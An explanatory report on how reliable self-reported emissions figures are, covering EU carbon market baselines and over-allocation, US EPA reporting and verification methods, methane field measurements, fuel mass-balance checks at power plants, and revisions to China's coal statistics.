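In the first phase of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave out almost all the allowances for free, mostly in proportion to firms' past carbon dioxide emissions. They relied on the firms to report those emissions, which served as the baseline, the starting figure against which a regulator sets later limits. Firms had a strong reason to report, because one that sent no figures would have received no free allowances, but there was a risk that they would overstate their emissions.

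A first declaration is easier to inflate than a later one, because the regulator has no earlier figure from the same site to compare it with. Suppose a cement plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year but declares 110,000, and its government gives it one allowance for each tonne declared. The plant gets 10,000 spare allowances a year, worth €150,000 at the summer 2006 price of roughly €15 each. If its records support any figure between 100,000 and 110,000, the plant can declare the highest without lying.

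### Collecting the figures

The EU adopted its trading law in 2003 and gave governments until March 2004 to submit national allocation plans, which set out how many allowances each country would issue and how many each installation would get. *The Allocation of European Union Allowances* (Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman, 2006) covers ten countries that issued more than 70% of the allowances. Nearly all lacked emissions data for individual installations. Their national totals were good, but statisticians had calculated them from countrywide energy use, which does not show how much fuel each factory burned.

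Governments also had no legal power to demand the data, so they asked industry to volunteer it while they prepared the necessary laws. The deadline left little time to check it. Some countries had older figures for some of the same sites, and these differed from the new submissions by up to 20%. Buchner and colleagues do not say how often the newer figure was higher. Denmark avoided most of these problems because it already ran its own carbon trading scheme.

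Some of the upward bias in the baselines was lawful. Most governments set a plant's baseline by averaging its emissions over several recent years, and the UK let firms drop an unrepresentative low year. A plant that emitted 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 tonnes has an average of 100,000, but dropping the lowest year raises it to 105,000. Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic let a plant use its latest emissions instead of the average if they were higher.

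Governments cross-checked submissions against whatever other information they had. Firms also had an interest in exposing each other's exaggerations, because once a government had fixed its total, any extra allowance for one firm left fewer for the others.

### From declarations to allowances

The harm from an inflated baseline depends on how the government sets the total number of allowances. Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes, and the government divides 190 allowances between them in proportion to the emissions they declare. If both are honest, each gets 95. If one declares 110, it gets 99.5 and the honest firm gets 90.5. If both declare 110, each gets 95 again, but either firm would now lose allowances by switching to an honest figure. If the government instead sets the total by adding up the declarations, the two inflated figures produce 220 allowances for 200 tonnes of emissions.

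In practice governments did something in between. They projected emissions for 2005 to 2007 with economic models, which they needed the firms' data to fit to the industries in the scheme. If a baseline is 5% too high, a projection of 3% growth ends up about 8% above the true starting point. Most governments then gave industry other than electricity generation as many allowances as they expected it to need. The projections did limit allocations somewhat, because a plausible forecast for a whole sector is lower than the total its firms would like to receive.

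The European Commission reviewed the plans and cut several of them by a total of 290 million allowances. It also insisted that governments should not adjust allocations afterwards, because a firm that expects to lose its spare allowances has little reason to reduce emissions. The same rule would have let a firm that had inflated its baseline keep the extra allowances.

### Spring 2006

In early 2006 each installation had to submit an independently verified report of its 2005 emissions. Nobody had seen a reliable total for the scheme before. *Over-Allocation or Abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) reports that an allowance cost €29.20 on Monday 24 April. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their installations had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations, and the price fell by about 10%. France and the Walloon region of Belgium then reported similar surpluses,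 and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday's close the price was €13.35, a fall of 54% in four days.

On 15 May the Commission published figures for 21 countries, which appear in Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme Delivers First Verified Emissions Data For Installations* (2006). Later counts by Ellerman and Buchner and by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, in *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009), found a larger surplus.

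| Count | Allowances (millions) | Verified emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 countries, 2005, published in May 2006 | 1,829 a year | 1,785 | 44 (2.4%) |
| 23 countries, 2005, updated to October 2006 | 2,088 | 2,007 | 81 (3.9%) |
| Whole scheme, 2005 to 2007 | 6,542 | 6,093 | 449 (6.9%) |

The surplus for 2005 grew mainly because the May figures left out Poland, which had a large surplus. Denmark had also handed out 40% of its three-year total in the first year, while the May count spread that total evenly over the three years. The combined three-year total includes allowances that governments had held back for new installations and auctions.

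The surplus varied widely by country and sector. British installations emitted 18% more than their allocation, while Lithuanian ones used only about half of theirs. Across the EU, power stations were slightly short of allowances, and iron, steel and coke works had about 20% too many.

The allowance price stayed near €15 until late September 2006, then fell to almost nothing by July 2007. Firms could not carry first-phase allowances into the second phase, so spare allowances became worthless once it was clear that there were more than enough.

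### Too many allowances or real cuts

A surplus does not prove that governments had been too generous, since a firm that cuts its emissions also ends up with spare allowances. Ellerman and Buchner define over-allocation as allowances beyond what firms would have emitted without the scheme. Abatement is the amount by which firms cut emissions because of it. It follows that

surplus = (allowances − emissions without the scheme) + (emissions without the scheme − actual emissions)

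where the first bracket is over-allocation and the second is abatement. Emissions without the scheme cancel out, so the surplus is the same whatever they would have been. The dispute over the cause is therefore a dispute about a quantity that nobody could observe.

To estimate abatement, Ellerman and Buchner treated the baselines, which totalled 2,078 million tonnes, as emissions in 2002. They raised each country's figure by its economic growth rate minus the recent rate of decline in its carbon intensity. This gave 2,150 million tonnes for 2005. Verified emissions were 144 million tonnes lower, which would be the abatement.

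But the firms supplied the baselines, so Ellerman and Buchner asked how large the bias in them would have to be for the abatement to disappear. It would have to be 5% in the fifteen older member states and 12% in the eight eastern European ones. They thought the eastern baselines were less reliable because historical data there were poor and the economies were changing fast. The last row of the table below is calculated from their figures by subtraction.

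| Million tonnes, 2005 | Baselines as declared | Baselines cut by 5% (west) and 12% (east) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,078 | 1,946 |
| Emissions without the scheme | 2,150 | 2,014 |
| Abatement | 144 | 8 |
| Over-allocation | −62 | 74 |

If the declared baselines were right, governments issued fewer allowances than firms needed and the whole surplus came from abatement, whereas with the lower baselines over-allocation explains nearly all of it. Ellerman and Buchner considered a bias that large unlikely across whole regions, though likely at some individual sites. They concluded that abatement was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes, and called half of their central estimate "not unreasonable" but arbitrary. To their knowledge, nobody had measured the bias.

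Ellerman and Buchner also looked for over-allocation country by country. They divided each country's net surplus by the combined surplus of the installations that had one. In a country with a tight total, some installations run short, so the ratio is well below 1. In Lithuania only three installations out of 100 ran short, and the ratio was almost exactly 1. Countries with a ratio above 0.6 had handed out 29% of all allowances, and their combined surplus was about 100 million. Ellerman and Buchner treat that as the maximum over-allocation, because some of it could reflect abatement or an unexpectedly weak year. The figure is larger than the 74 million in the table because it leaves out the countries that ran short.

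Ellerman and Buchner's journal version, *Over-allocation or abatement* (2008), added data for 2006 and found emissions about 3% below allocations over the two years. In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009) used a statistical model of past industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted without the scheme. They concluded that over-allocation, under-allocation, abatement and emissions inflation (the reverse of abatement) all occurred between 2005 and 2007.

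Comparing two years of verified emissions avoids the need for baselines. According to the European Commission (2007), emissions rose by 0.3% in 2006, after adjustment for new installations, while the EU economy grew by 3%. If carbon intensity had kept falling by 0.8% a year, the rate Ellerman and Buchner give for 2000 to 2004, emissions would have risen by about 2.2%, or nearly 40 million tonnes more than they did. Some of that difference may be due to weather and fuel prices, which had pushed emissions up in 2005.

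There was probably some abatement, but most experts attribute the surplus to over-allocation rather than to the scheme, according to the National Audit Office. It is much less clear how much of the over-allocation came from inflated baselines, because forecasts that were too high would also have caused it. British industry outside the power sector emitted nearly 15% less than its allocation, and the firms that the National Audit Office surveyed most often gave falling output as the reason for their spare allowances.

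### What the EU changed

For the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, the Commission could judge the plans against verified emissions. It rejected ten of the first eleven it received and approved only five of the 27 plans without changes. According to the European Commission, the cap for this phase was about 6.5% below the 2005 level. Verified baselines removed one source of error, but another large surplus built up because the 2008 financial crisis cut industrial output, which could not be forecast from past emissions.

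The third phase, from 2013, removed most of the links between a firm's own figures and the allowances it received. The EU replaced the national caps with a single cap, which aimed to bring 2020 emissions 21% below the verified 2005 level, and no firm could raise that cap by exaggerating its emissions. Auctioning became the default, and a firm that has to buy its allowances gains nothing from having declared higher emissions in the past. Agora Energiewende puts the share of allowances auctioned at 57%.

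Firms that still received free allowances got them under common benchmarks, which set a standard amount of emissions per tonne of product based on the most efficient tenth of installations. If the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes and a plant makes 100,000 tonnes of product, it starts from 80,000 allowances whether it emits 75,000 tonnes or 95,000. Governments had tried benchmarks for the first phase, but this was difficult because factories in the same industry make different products, and the Netherlands drew up 120 benchmarks before giving up.

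Under a benchmark, a firm gains by overstating how much it produced. Production is easier to check than past emissions, because it leaves sales invoices and delivery records. EU law also required governments to collect verified data for every installation before the third phase began.

### Which way a figure leans

Whether a company gains from overstating or understating its emissions depends on how the figure is used. A cement company benefits from a high figure for 2003 if that figure determines how many allowances it receives, and from a low figure for 2005 if it must surrender an allowance for every tonne. If a law required it to cut emissions by a fixed percentage, a high starting figure would make the cut easier to achieve. If the figure only decides whether a site has to report at all, as with the US threshold of 25,000 tonnes, the company benefits from a low one.

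Abatement is estimated by subtracting annual emissions from the baseline. Firms had reason to overstate the baseline and understate annual emissions, and either error would make abatement look larger than it was. Ellerman and Buchner's estimate of 144 million tonnes is therefore best read as close to an upper bound, although independent verification should have limited the error in the annual figures.

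A company can also have reasons both to overstate and to understate the same figure. The Commission expected governments to use 2005 emissions when planning the second phase, and the UK continued to base allocations for industry outside the power sector on past emissions. Suppose a government gave each installation annual allowances for the five years from 2008 equal to its average emissions over 2005 and two other years. For each extra tonne reported for 2005, the firm would surrender one more allowance straight away, but would later receive an extra third of an allowance in each of the five years, or 1.67 in all. If allowances in the two phases were worth the same, the firm would gain by over-reporting, or even by burning more fuel.

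Records that firms made before they knew about the scheme would be less prone to this kind of error. Germany wanted to base allocations on emissions in 1990, well before the scheme, but by 2003 reliable 1990 figures for individual installations no longer existed.

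## How emissions figures are calculated, and what field measurements found

The verified figures that replaced firms' baselines in the EU carbon market are mostly calculations. Most companies measure the fuel they burn, or something else that is easier to measure than the gas leaving their sites, and convert it into tonnes of gas. The accuracy of their figures therefore depends largely on the conversion.

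### Calculating emissions from fuel

For a boiler that burns natural gas, the simplest US calculation is

carbon dioxide = fuel burned × energy content of the fuel × emission factor

Suppose a factory burns 500 million cubic feet of natural gas in a year. EPA's default energy content is 0.001026 million British thermal units per cubic foot, so the gas contains 513,000 million British thermal units. The default emission factor is 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units. Multiplying the two gives about 27,220 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

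The factory measured only the quantity of gas, and the other two numbers came from EPA's tables. EPA has four tiers of methods for calculating emissions from burned fuel (Chiu, 2012, *US EPA Mandatory GHG Reporting Program Update*). Companies using the higher tiers replace default values with measurements.

| US tier | What the company measures | What it takes from EPA's tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quantity of fuel | Energy content and emission factor |
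| 2 | Quantity and energy content of fuel | Emission factor |
| 3 | Quantity and carbon content of fuel | Nothing |
| 4 | Carbon dioxide in the chimney | Nothing |

Default values work well for pipeline gas, which is mostly methane wherever it comes from. They work less well for coal, because its carbon content depends on the mine and on how damp the coal is. Under the third tier, a company sends samples to a laboratory and multiplies the carbon in the fuel by 44/12, the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule divided by that of a carbon atom. If a plant burns 10,000 tonnes of coal and the samples average 60% carbon, it reports 22,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the samples happened to come from a part of the heap with less carbon and the true average was 63%, the plant emitted 23,100 tonnes.

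The quantity of fuel is usually the most reliable number, because the supplier also meters it for billing. Fuel records are therefore useful for checking a report from outside the company.

### Measuring the chimney

A continuous monitor is an instrument in a chimney that measures emissions without interruption, so the plant does not need to know what is in its fuel. The monitor records the concentration of carbon dioxide and the flow of gas, and software multiplies the two. If a million cubic metres of gas pass up the chimney in an hour and 12% of it is carbon dioxide, the plant has emitted 120,000 cubic metres of carbon dioxide, or 235 tonnes at about 1.96 kilograms per cubic metre.

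If the flow sensor reads 4% low, the plant will report 226 tonnes instead, and its hourly readings will look normal. Software can spot a missing hour or an impossible concentration, but finding a steady error requires testing the instrument. In *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019), the EPA's Office of Inspector General judged the data screening effective but thought the agency could do more to verify that the monitoring systems were working properly. The EPA agreed with the office's recommendations.

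Many US power plants already had such monitors, because an older acid rain programme required them to report their carbon dioxide emissions. EPA copies those figures into the greenhouse gas reports automatically, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (Renewal)*. Power plants are also the programme's largest direct emitters. Chiu puts their 2010 emissions at 2,324 million tonnes, against 183 million for refineries, the next largest group. Much of the registry's direct total is therefore based on comparatively good data.

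### Counting equipment

Leaks are much harder to measure than chimney gases. An oil and gas producer may have thousands of valves, tanks and pumps, any of which might leak methane, the main component of natural gas. For many of these, companies have used a calculation of the form

methane = number of devices × default leak rate × hours in use

Suppose a hypothetical producer has 1,000 gas-powered valve controllers and assumes that each releases 0.2 cubic metres of methane an hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that comes to 1.75 million cubic metres, or about 1,190 tonnes.

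The reported figure changes when the producer buys or scraps a controller, but not when a controller jams open or a mechanic repairs one. Two producers with the same equipment therefore report the same methane even if only one maintains it carefully. A factory's estimate based on fuel tracks its actual emissions better, because burning more fuel raises the reported figure.

The reported total also depends on how the rules convert methane into carbon dioxide equivalent. Starting with the 2024 reporting year, EPA counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes instead of 25, according to its *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*. This would have raised the invented producer's figure by 12%, from about 29,750 tonnes to 33,320, even though its emissions were the same.

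### How much uncertainty the EU allows

EU operators also use tiers, but an EU tier limits error. Under the EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, the tier for fuel quantity sets the maximum uncertainty allowed over a year. Uncertainty here means the range around the reported quantity that should contain the true quantity 95% of the time.

| EU tier | Maximum uncertainty in the quantity of fuel |
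|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% |
| 2 | ±5% |
| 3 | ±2.5% |
| 4 | ±1.5% |

Installations that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must normally meet the highest tier for their main fuels, while smaller ones can use lower tiers. An operator can ask to drop one or two tiers, depending on the installation's size, if it shows that the required tier is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. It can estimate very small fuel streams without meeting any tier. The rules therefore require the most precision where a given percentage error would amount to the most tonnes. At a plant that emits 200,000 tonnes, an uncertainty of 1.5% is 3,000 tonnes and one of 7.5% is 15,000.

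Other tiers apply to energy content and the emission factor. If the errors are independent, the overall uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. With 1.5% for the quantity of fuel and 1% for each of the other two, it is about 2.1%, less than their sum of 3.5%.

The tiers limit the size of errors but do less to prevent consistent under-reporting. A meter that reads 1% low all year is within the limit for the highest tier, and it saves the 200,000-tonne plant 2,000 allowances. The regulation forbids figures that are systematically or knowingly inaccurate, but an authority would have to find the bias before it could enforce this rule. The limits also apply only to fuels and equipment listed in the monitoring plan. If an operator leaves out a boiler, all the remaining meters can meet the highest tier while the error in the installation's total is much larger than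 that tier allows.

### After a US report arrives

In the US programme, the software calculates many of the emissions figures, but reporters who disagree with a figure can enter a different one. They can also leave a warning unresolved without explaining why, according to EPA's *Electronic Greenhouse Gas Reporting Tool (e-GGRT) Training Webinar* (2022), though an explanation may prevent a query later. Reports are normally due by 31 March, and EPA usually starts sending queries in early May.

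The company then has 45 days to correct the report or show that it contains no "substantive" errors, which EPA defines as errors that affect the quantity of emissions or prevent staff from verifying the data. The 45 days include the time EPA takes to reply, and a company that needs longer must ask for a 30-day extension before they run out.

Companies must also file a corrected report if they discover a mistake themselves, and EPA accepts corrections at any time. EPA periodically updates the public data to include them, so the published total for a given year may change.

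EPA's guides to this process do not say how many reports staff query or companies correct, so it is hard to judge how effective the checks are. Even a published rate would be ambiguous, because if companies corrected 5% of their reports, the rest could be accurate or the checks could be weak. But EPA keeps old versions of its summary files, so a researcher could at least compare them and count the facilities whose figures for a given year were later revised up or down.

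E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* describes a study by researchers from Harvard Business School and the University of Michigan of voluntary reports that 724 S&P 500 firms published between 2010 and 2024. Many firms later revised their first estimates, usually upwards. No federal law governs those estimates and EPA does not check them, so the finding may not apply to EPA's programme. But it suggests that first estimates of emissions tend to be too low, perhaps because a company is more likely to forget a source than to invent one.

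EPA expected to spend an average of $9.9 million a year on the whole programme and puts the number of respondents at 12,434, which works out at about $800 each. That has to cover software, the help desk and publication as well as verification. The respondents' own costs average about $7,650. EPA's budget allows thousands of automatic checks but visits to only a small fraction of sites. Chiu describes site visits as targeted and made "as necessary".

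### What the checks cannot detect

In some cases EPA does not receive the numbers behind a calculation, because several industries regard their inputs, such as the quantity of raw material they use, as trade secrets. In 2014 EPA adopted a different way of verifying reports for 23 parts of the rules, described in its *Supporting Materials for Revisions to Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. The reporter enters the inputs into software that uses them to check the result, then saves them on its own computer. EPA can find out whether the arithmetic is right, but its staff cannot look through the inputs for suspicious patterns unless they ask for the company's records.

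A more serious problem arises when the arithmetic and inputs are right but the prescribed factor is wrong. Comparing a facility with its peers or with its own previous report will not reveal the error, because all those figures are calculated with the same factor.

An emission factor for leaks can easily be wrong because a few sites may release most of the gas. Suppose a region has 1,000 well sites, of which 990 each leak 1 kilogram of methane an hour and ten, where something has broken, each leak 200 kilograms. The true total is 2,990 kilograms an hour. If engineers set the default leak rate by measuring 50 sites chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that they will miss all ten bad sites and set the rate at 1 kilogram. All 1,000 sites will then report correctly under the rules, but the registry total will be about a third of the true emissions.

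A better survey would correct the regional total but not the individual reports. If the engineers visited every site and set the rate at the true average of about 3 kilograms, the total would be right, but 990 sites would report three times what they emit and the ten broken ones would report 3 kilograms instead of 200. Because every site would report the same figure, the registry would not help anyone decide which sites to inspect.

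### Measuring methane in the field

Researchers can test the official figures by measuring methane in the air around oil and gas sites. The official figures include both the reports that companies file and the Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks, in which EPA estimates emissions for the whole country. Comparing them with field measurements means something different for each.

EPA builds the inventory mainly from national statistics, and it includes sources that never report, such as farms, homes and small industrial sites. Chiu gives several reasons why the inventory and company reports can differ for the same industry. For example, the two may define the industry differently, or EPA may apply an international default factor where companies used measurements from their own sites.

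The inventory and the company reports are also not independent. EPA uses company reports directly to improve the inventory in 11 categories of industrial processes and products, and it has used oil and gas companies' reports to update the inventory's emission factors and equipment counts. A mistake in company reports can therefore spread to the inventory, so agreement between the two is not strong evidence that either is right.

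The best-known field studies compare their results with the inventory. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (2018), Alvarez and colleagues scaled up ground measurements from oil and gas sites to the whole country and checked the result against aircraft measurements. They estimated substantially more methane than the inventory did. Their explanation was that the inventory's methods miss gas that escapes when equipment is not working normally, as in the invented region above.

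*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) used aerial measurements of well sites and pipelines in several producing regions. Aircraft cannot detect the smallest leaks, so the researchers estimated those by simulation. The estimated share of gas that escaped was again well above the share in the inventory. It varied widely between regions, and a very small proportion of well sites usually accounted for most well-site methane.

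These studies are good evidence that the inventory was too low for oil and gas, but weaker evidence that any company's report was wrong. Small producers fall below the reporting threshold, so a region's measured emissions should exceed the reported total even if every report is accurate. To test the reports, researchers need to match measurements to the sites that companies reported, for the same year.

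### Objections to the field studies

Critics of these studies, including some in the industry, object that an aircraft observes a site for only a few seconds, while a company reports emissions for a whole year. Averaging over many sites accounts for leaks that come and go, because if a valve is open a tenth of the time, about a tenth of the flights will catch it. The objection is stronger when releases happen at the same time of day as the flights.

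If a crew clears liquid from a well for one hour during each day's eight-hour shift, and this releases 80 kilograms of methane, the average over 24 hours is 3.3 kilograms an hour. A plane that flies only during the shift has a one-in-eight chance of seeing the release, so its average reading will be 10 kilograms an hour, three times the true average. Daytime flights correctly measure methane from a stuck valve or a flare that has gone out, because those emissions don't depend on working hours. The size of the bias depends on how much of the methane comes from scheduled work, which night flights or operators' maintenance logs would help to establish.

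Another objection is that the methane may come from somewhere else, such as cattle or a landfill. Researchers can check by looking for ethane, which often accompanies methane from oil and gas but does not come from cattle. Extrapolating to places nobody surveyed is harder to defend, particularly since Sherwin and colleagues found large differences between regions. Still, ground and aircraft measurements have different weaknesses, and both gave totals above the inventory, so these objections could narrow the gap considerably without closing it.

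### When the method changes

A change in the rules offers another way to test whether a compliant report can be far from the truth. To fill gaps in the data, EPA revised its rules for oil and gas companies in May 2024. The revised rules include a category for large releases that equipment counts would miss. Most of the changes apply from the 2025 reporting year. Reports for that year are due by 30 October 2026, so there is not yet a complete set under the new method.

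In 2025 one consultant predicted that some companies would report four to ten times as much methane under the new method. In spring 2026 another expected an increase of about 16%. Both forecasts appear in *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026), an article from the climate news site DeSmog that quotes people in the industry and documents that the National Security Archive obtained under freedom of information law.

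Both could be right. If a company with 3% of all reported methane reported five times as much, and the rest reported 4% more, the total would rise by 16%. The forecasts are weaker evidence than filed reports would be. EQT, a large gas producer, has said that its reported methane rose in 2025 partly because of the revised rule.

According to DeSmog, oil and gas companies have urged EPA to keep the reporting programme while privately pressing it to weaken the methane rules. One energy analyst told a trade group in 2023 that the revision would be a "major PR headache" because companies would have to report things that may have gone unreported before. The companies also had a financial reason to prefer low figures because EPA planned to charge them for some of the methane they reported, until Congress blocked the charge in March 2025.

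If a company's reported methane quadruples only because the calculation method changed, at least one of the two figures must be far from the truth, even though the company followed the rules both times. The higher figure may not be the more accurate one, because the new emission factors could be too high. Site measurements could show which figure is closer, provided that companies have to keep reporting, but EPA has proposed suspending most oil and gas reports until 2034.

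## Checking reports against fuel purchases and energy records

Methane can leak without leaving any paperwork, but the carbon dioxide from a boiler comes from fuel that somebody sold, delivered and weighed. A mass-balance check tests a report against physical inputs and outputs, which must add up. For fuel, the balance is

fuel burned = opening stock + purchases − sales − closing stock

Burning fuel cannot create carbon, so the carbon in the fuel a plant buys limits how much carbon dioxide it can emit from that fuel. Purchase records can also be used to check reports about any goods that companies buy and keep, including AI chips.

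### One plant, step by step

Suppose a coal-fired power station starts the year with 400,000 tonnes of coal in its yard. It buys 2,000,000 tonnes and resells 50,000, and a survey on 31 December finds 350,000 tonnes left. The station has therefore burned 2,000,000 tonnes. If 60% of the coal is carbon, and each tonne of carbon produces at most 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the station has emitted up to 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

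A coal plant's true emissions are usually a little lower than the carbon in its fuel implies, because some carbon stays in the ash. Quick (2013), in *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, estimated that ignoring this overstates a plant's emissions by 0.3% to 4.4%. Chemicals that remove acid gases from the smoke can also release carbon dioxide, which adds 0.4% on average.

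Quick also gives typical errors for the weights. Commercial scales are accurate to about 0.25%, but a survey of a coal pile may be 5% out. With those figures, the invented plant's balance looks like this:

| Item | Tonnes of coal | Uncertainty | Uncertainty in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 | ±5% | ±20,000 |
| Purchases | 2,000,000 | ±0.25% | ±5,000 |
| Sales | 50,000 | ±0.25% | ±125 |
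| Closing stock | 350,000 | ±5% | ±17,500 |
| Fuel burned | 2,000,000 | ±1.4% | ±27,000 |

The last row combines the other four, treating their errors as independent. Nearly all of the combined uncertainty comes from the two coal piles. If the plant knows the carbon content of its coal to within 1.5%, the uncertainty in its carbon dioxide emissions is about 2%, or 89,000 tonnes.

Now suppose the plant's chimney monitor gives 4.2 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of 4%, or 168,000 tonnes. Combining the uncertainties in the two figures gives an uncertainty of about 190,000 tonnes in the gap between them. The actual gap is 200,000 tonnes, just large enough to be statistically significant. But about one honest plant in twenty would show a gap of more than 190,000 tonnes by chance, so a regulator that checked 200 honest plants would flag about ten of them. A gap of this size is therefore reason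 to ask the plant's operator for an explanation, but not to impose a fine.

Errors in the stock surveys matter less over longer periods. Each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so the errors in all but the first and last surveys cancel out. The uncertainty in the invented plant's coal use is about 16% over one month, 1.4% over one year and about 0.4% over five years.

An outsider without stock surveys can still put limits on how much fuel a plant burned. If suppliers' records show net purchases of 1.95 million tonnes in a year and the yard holds at most 0.5 million, the plant burned between 1.45 and 2.45 million tonnes. That range is too wide to be much use, but over five years of similar purchases it narrows to about 5% either side of the total purchased.

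### Chimney monitors against fuel records

US power plants are a good place to try this check because many of them report chimney measurements to EPA and fuel use to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency. EIA compares each plant's reported coal use with its deliveries and the change in its stocks. Researchers can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the reported fuel use and compare the result with EPA's figure.

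Three studies have done this on a large scale. *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008) matched 2004 records for 2,900 plants. Quick compared records for 210 coal plants, which produced more than two-thirds of US coal-fired electricity in 2009. *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data* (Gurney and colleagues, 2016) compared monthly figures from 2001 to 2009.

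| Study | Difference across all plants | Differences at single plants |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Sundquist | 3.5% in the national total | 16.9% on average |
| Quick | 0.7% on average | within ±10.8% at about 19 plants in 20 |
| Gurney and colleagues | median under 3% | over about 6% at nearly half, over about 13% at a fifth |

The overall differences are several times smaller than those at single plants because the plant differences go in both directions and mostly cancel. In Quick's sample, independent errors of the size found at single plants would typically leave a gap of about 0.4% in the average, compared with the actual gap of 0.7%.

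Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. EPA's database counted carbon dioxide from burning wood and other biomass as zero, while EIA's apparently did not. Leaving out plants with unusual fuels, which produce about 1% of emissions, cut the average difference Ackerman and Sundquist found from 16.9% to 11%. The two agencies also divided emissions between electricity and heat differently at plants that sell both.

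For the invented power station, a range of ±10.8% is ±475,000 tonnes, well over twice the 190,000 calculated from the instruments' stated errors. The station could leave out 8% of its emissions, about 350,000 tonnes a year, and still fall within that range. But if every plant in the country left out 8% of its chimney emissions, the national totals from fuel and from chimney readings would differ by about 8%, which would be easy to notice. Comparing fuel with chimney readings is therefore much better at detecting widespread under-reporting than under-reporting by a single plant.

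An error that is small relative to a state's total emissions can still be too large for judging whether the state has made a required cut. Suppose a state emits 100 million tonnes and has to cut 20 million. An error of 2 million is 2% of its emissions but 10% of the cut. Gurney and colleagues made this comparison for the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule that gave each state a target. In a third of the states, the difference between the two records exceeded 10% of the required cut.

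### Which record is wrong

Quick argued that the chimney monitors caused most of the disagreement. When each plant's emissions were divided by the electricity it generated, the monitor figures varied 30% more from plant to plant than the fuel figures did. Quick then used each set of figures to predict the other. Random error in the figures used to make a prediction flattens the fitted line. The slope was 1.01 when Quick predicted the monitor figures from the fuel figures, but only 0.60 the other way round, as one would expect if the monitors had the larger errors.

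The gas flow reading is probably the cause. Technicians calibrate the carbon dioxide sensor daily against bottled gas of known concentration, but nobody can send a known volume of gas as large as a power station's exhaust through a chimney, so they test the flow meter against another flow measurement, using one of several approved methods. Plants using the oldest method reported more carbon dioxide than their fuel implied, and plants using certain newer ones reported less. The choice of method explained less than half of the extra variation, and Quick could not identify what caused the rest.

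One possible objection to the statistical argument is that some plants may have calculated their coal use from the electricity they generated, in which case their fuel figures would vary little from plant to plant even if the figures were wrong. Gurney and colleagues concluded that it was impossible to tell whether one or both records were at fault. The link with the flow test is harder to explain away, so Quick's case seems fairly strong for coal plants.

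Quick estimated that the fuel-based figures have a minimum error of 1.6% for the average plant, and between 1.3% and 7.2% for individual plants. The average is probably too low for plants that keep large coal stocks, because Quick applied the survey error to the coal added to or removed from the pile, whereas the error grows with the size of the whole pile. For the invented plant, Quick's method would put the error from stocks at about 3,600 tonnes instead of 27,000.

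Quick and Marland (2019), in *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants*, later corrected some of these errors in 2013 data for 1,065 plants. They adjusted the fuel figures for unsuitable emission factors and the monitor figures for generating units missing from EPA's data. They could not make an objective correction at about 11% of the plants, where the two figures sometimes differed by more than 20% for reasons such as a missing unit or a record assigned to the wrong plant. Gurney told ASU News, in *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016), that some recalibration, good instruments and more openness from power companies could fix the problem.

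### Chinese coal

Errors at individual US plants mostly cancelled out in the national total, but in China the national and provincial totals disagreed. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes an energy balance for the whole country and one for each province, and firms supply much of the data through local statistics offices. The provincial figures should add up to the national one. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated emissions for 2010 from both sets. The provincial data gave 9,084 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 18% more than the 7,693 million tonnes from the national data.

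The bureau said the two sets differed because they used different factors to convert fuels into a standard unit of energy. If so, the physical tonnages should still have matched, but the provinces reported 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal and the national balance showed only 3,163 million. Coal washing and manufacturing each accounted for 37% of the gap.

Guan and colleagues gave two reasons. First, small firms mined 31% of China's coal in 2009, and most small firms had neither proper energy records nor staff qualified to report. Some mines the government had closed had also reopened or moved. Second, local and central officials had opposite motives. Local authorities were usually judged on economic growth, so they overstated output and then reported enough energy use to match it. The central government had promised to use energy 20% more efficiently by 2010, which pushed its figures down.

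A mass balance can suggest that something was left out or exaggerated, but it cannot show which. In 2009 the provinces together reported using 3,512 million tonnes of raw coal, 522 million more than the supply they reported. Guan and colleagues thought unrecorded output from small mines might explain most of the difference, but exaggerated consumption would have the same effect.

In *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015) estimated China's fuel use from production, trade and changes in stocks instead of consumption figures, much as one would for a single plant. Their total for 1997 to 2012 was 10% above the national statistics and 4% below the provincial ones, as one would expect if the provinces overstated their fuel use and the national statistics understated it. But coal from unrecorded mines would be missing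 from production data too, so their total could still be too low.

The bureau then raised its own figure for 2012 coal use from 3.53 billion tonnes in one edition of the official yearbook to 4.12 billion in the next, an increase of nearly 17%, according to Space Daily's *China raises coal use figure by hundreds of millions of tonnes*. EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) reports that coal use between 2000 and 2013, measured by energy content, was up to 14% higher than earlier figures showed. The new balances drew on a national economic census, according to the International Energy Agency's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*. They also assigned to industry most of the coal that had appeared as an unexplained difference between supply and use.

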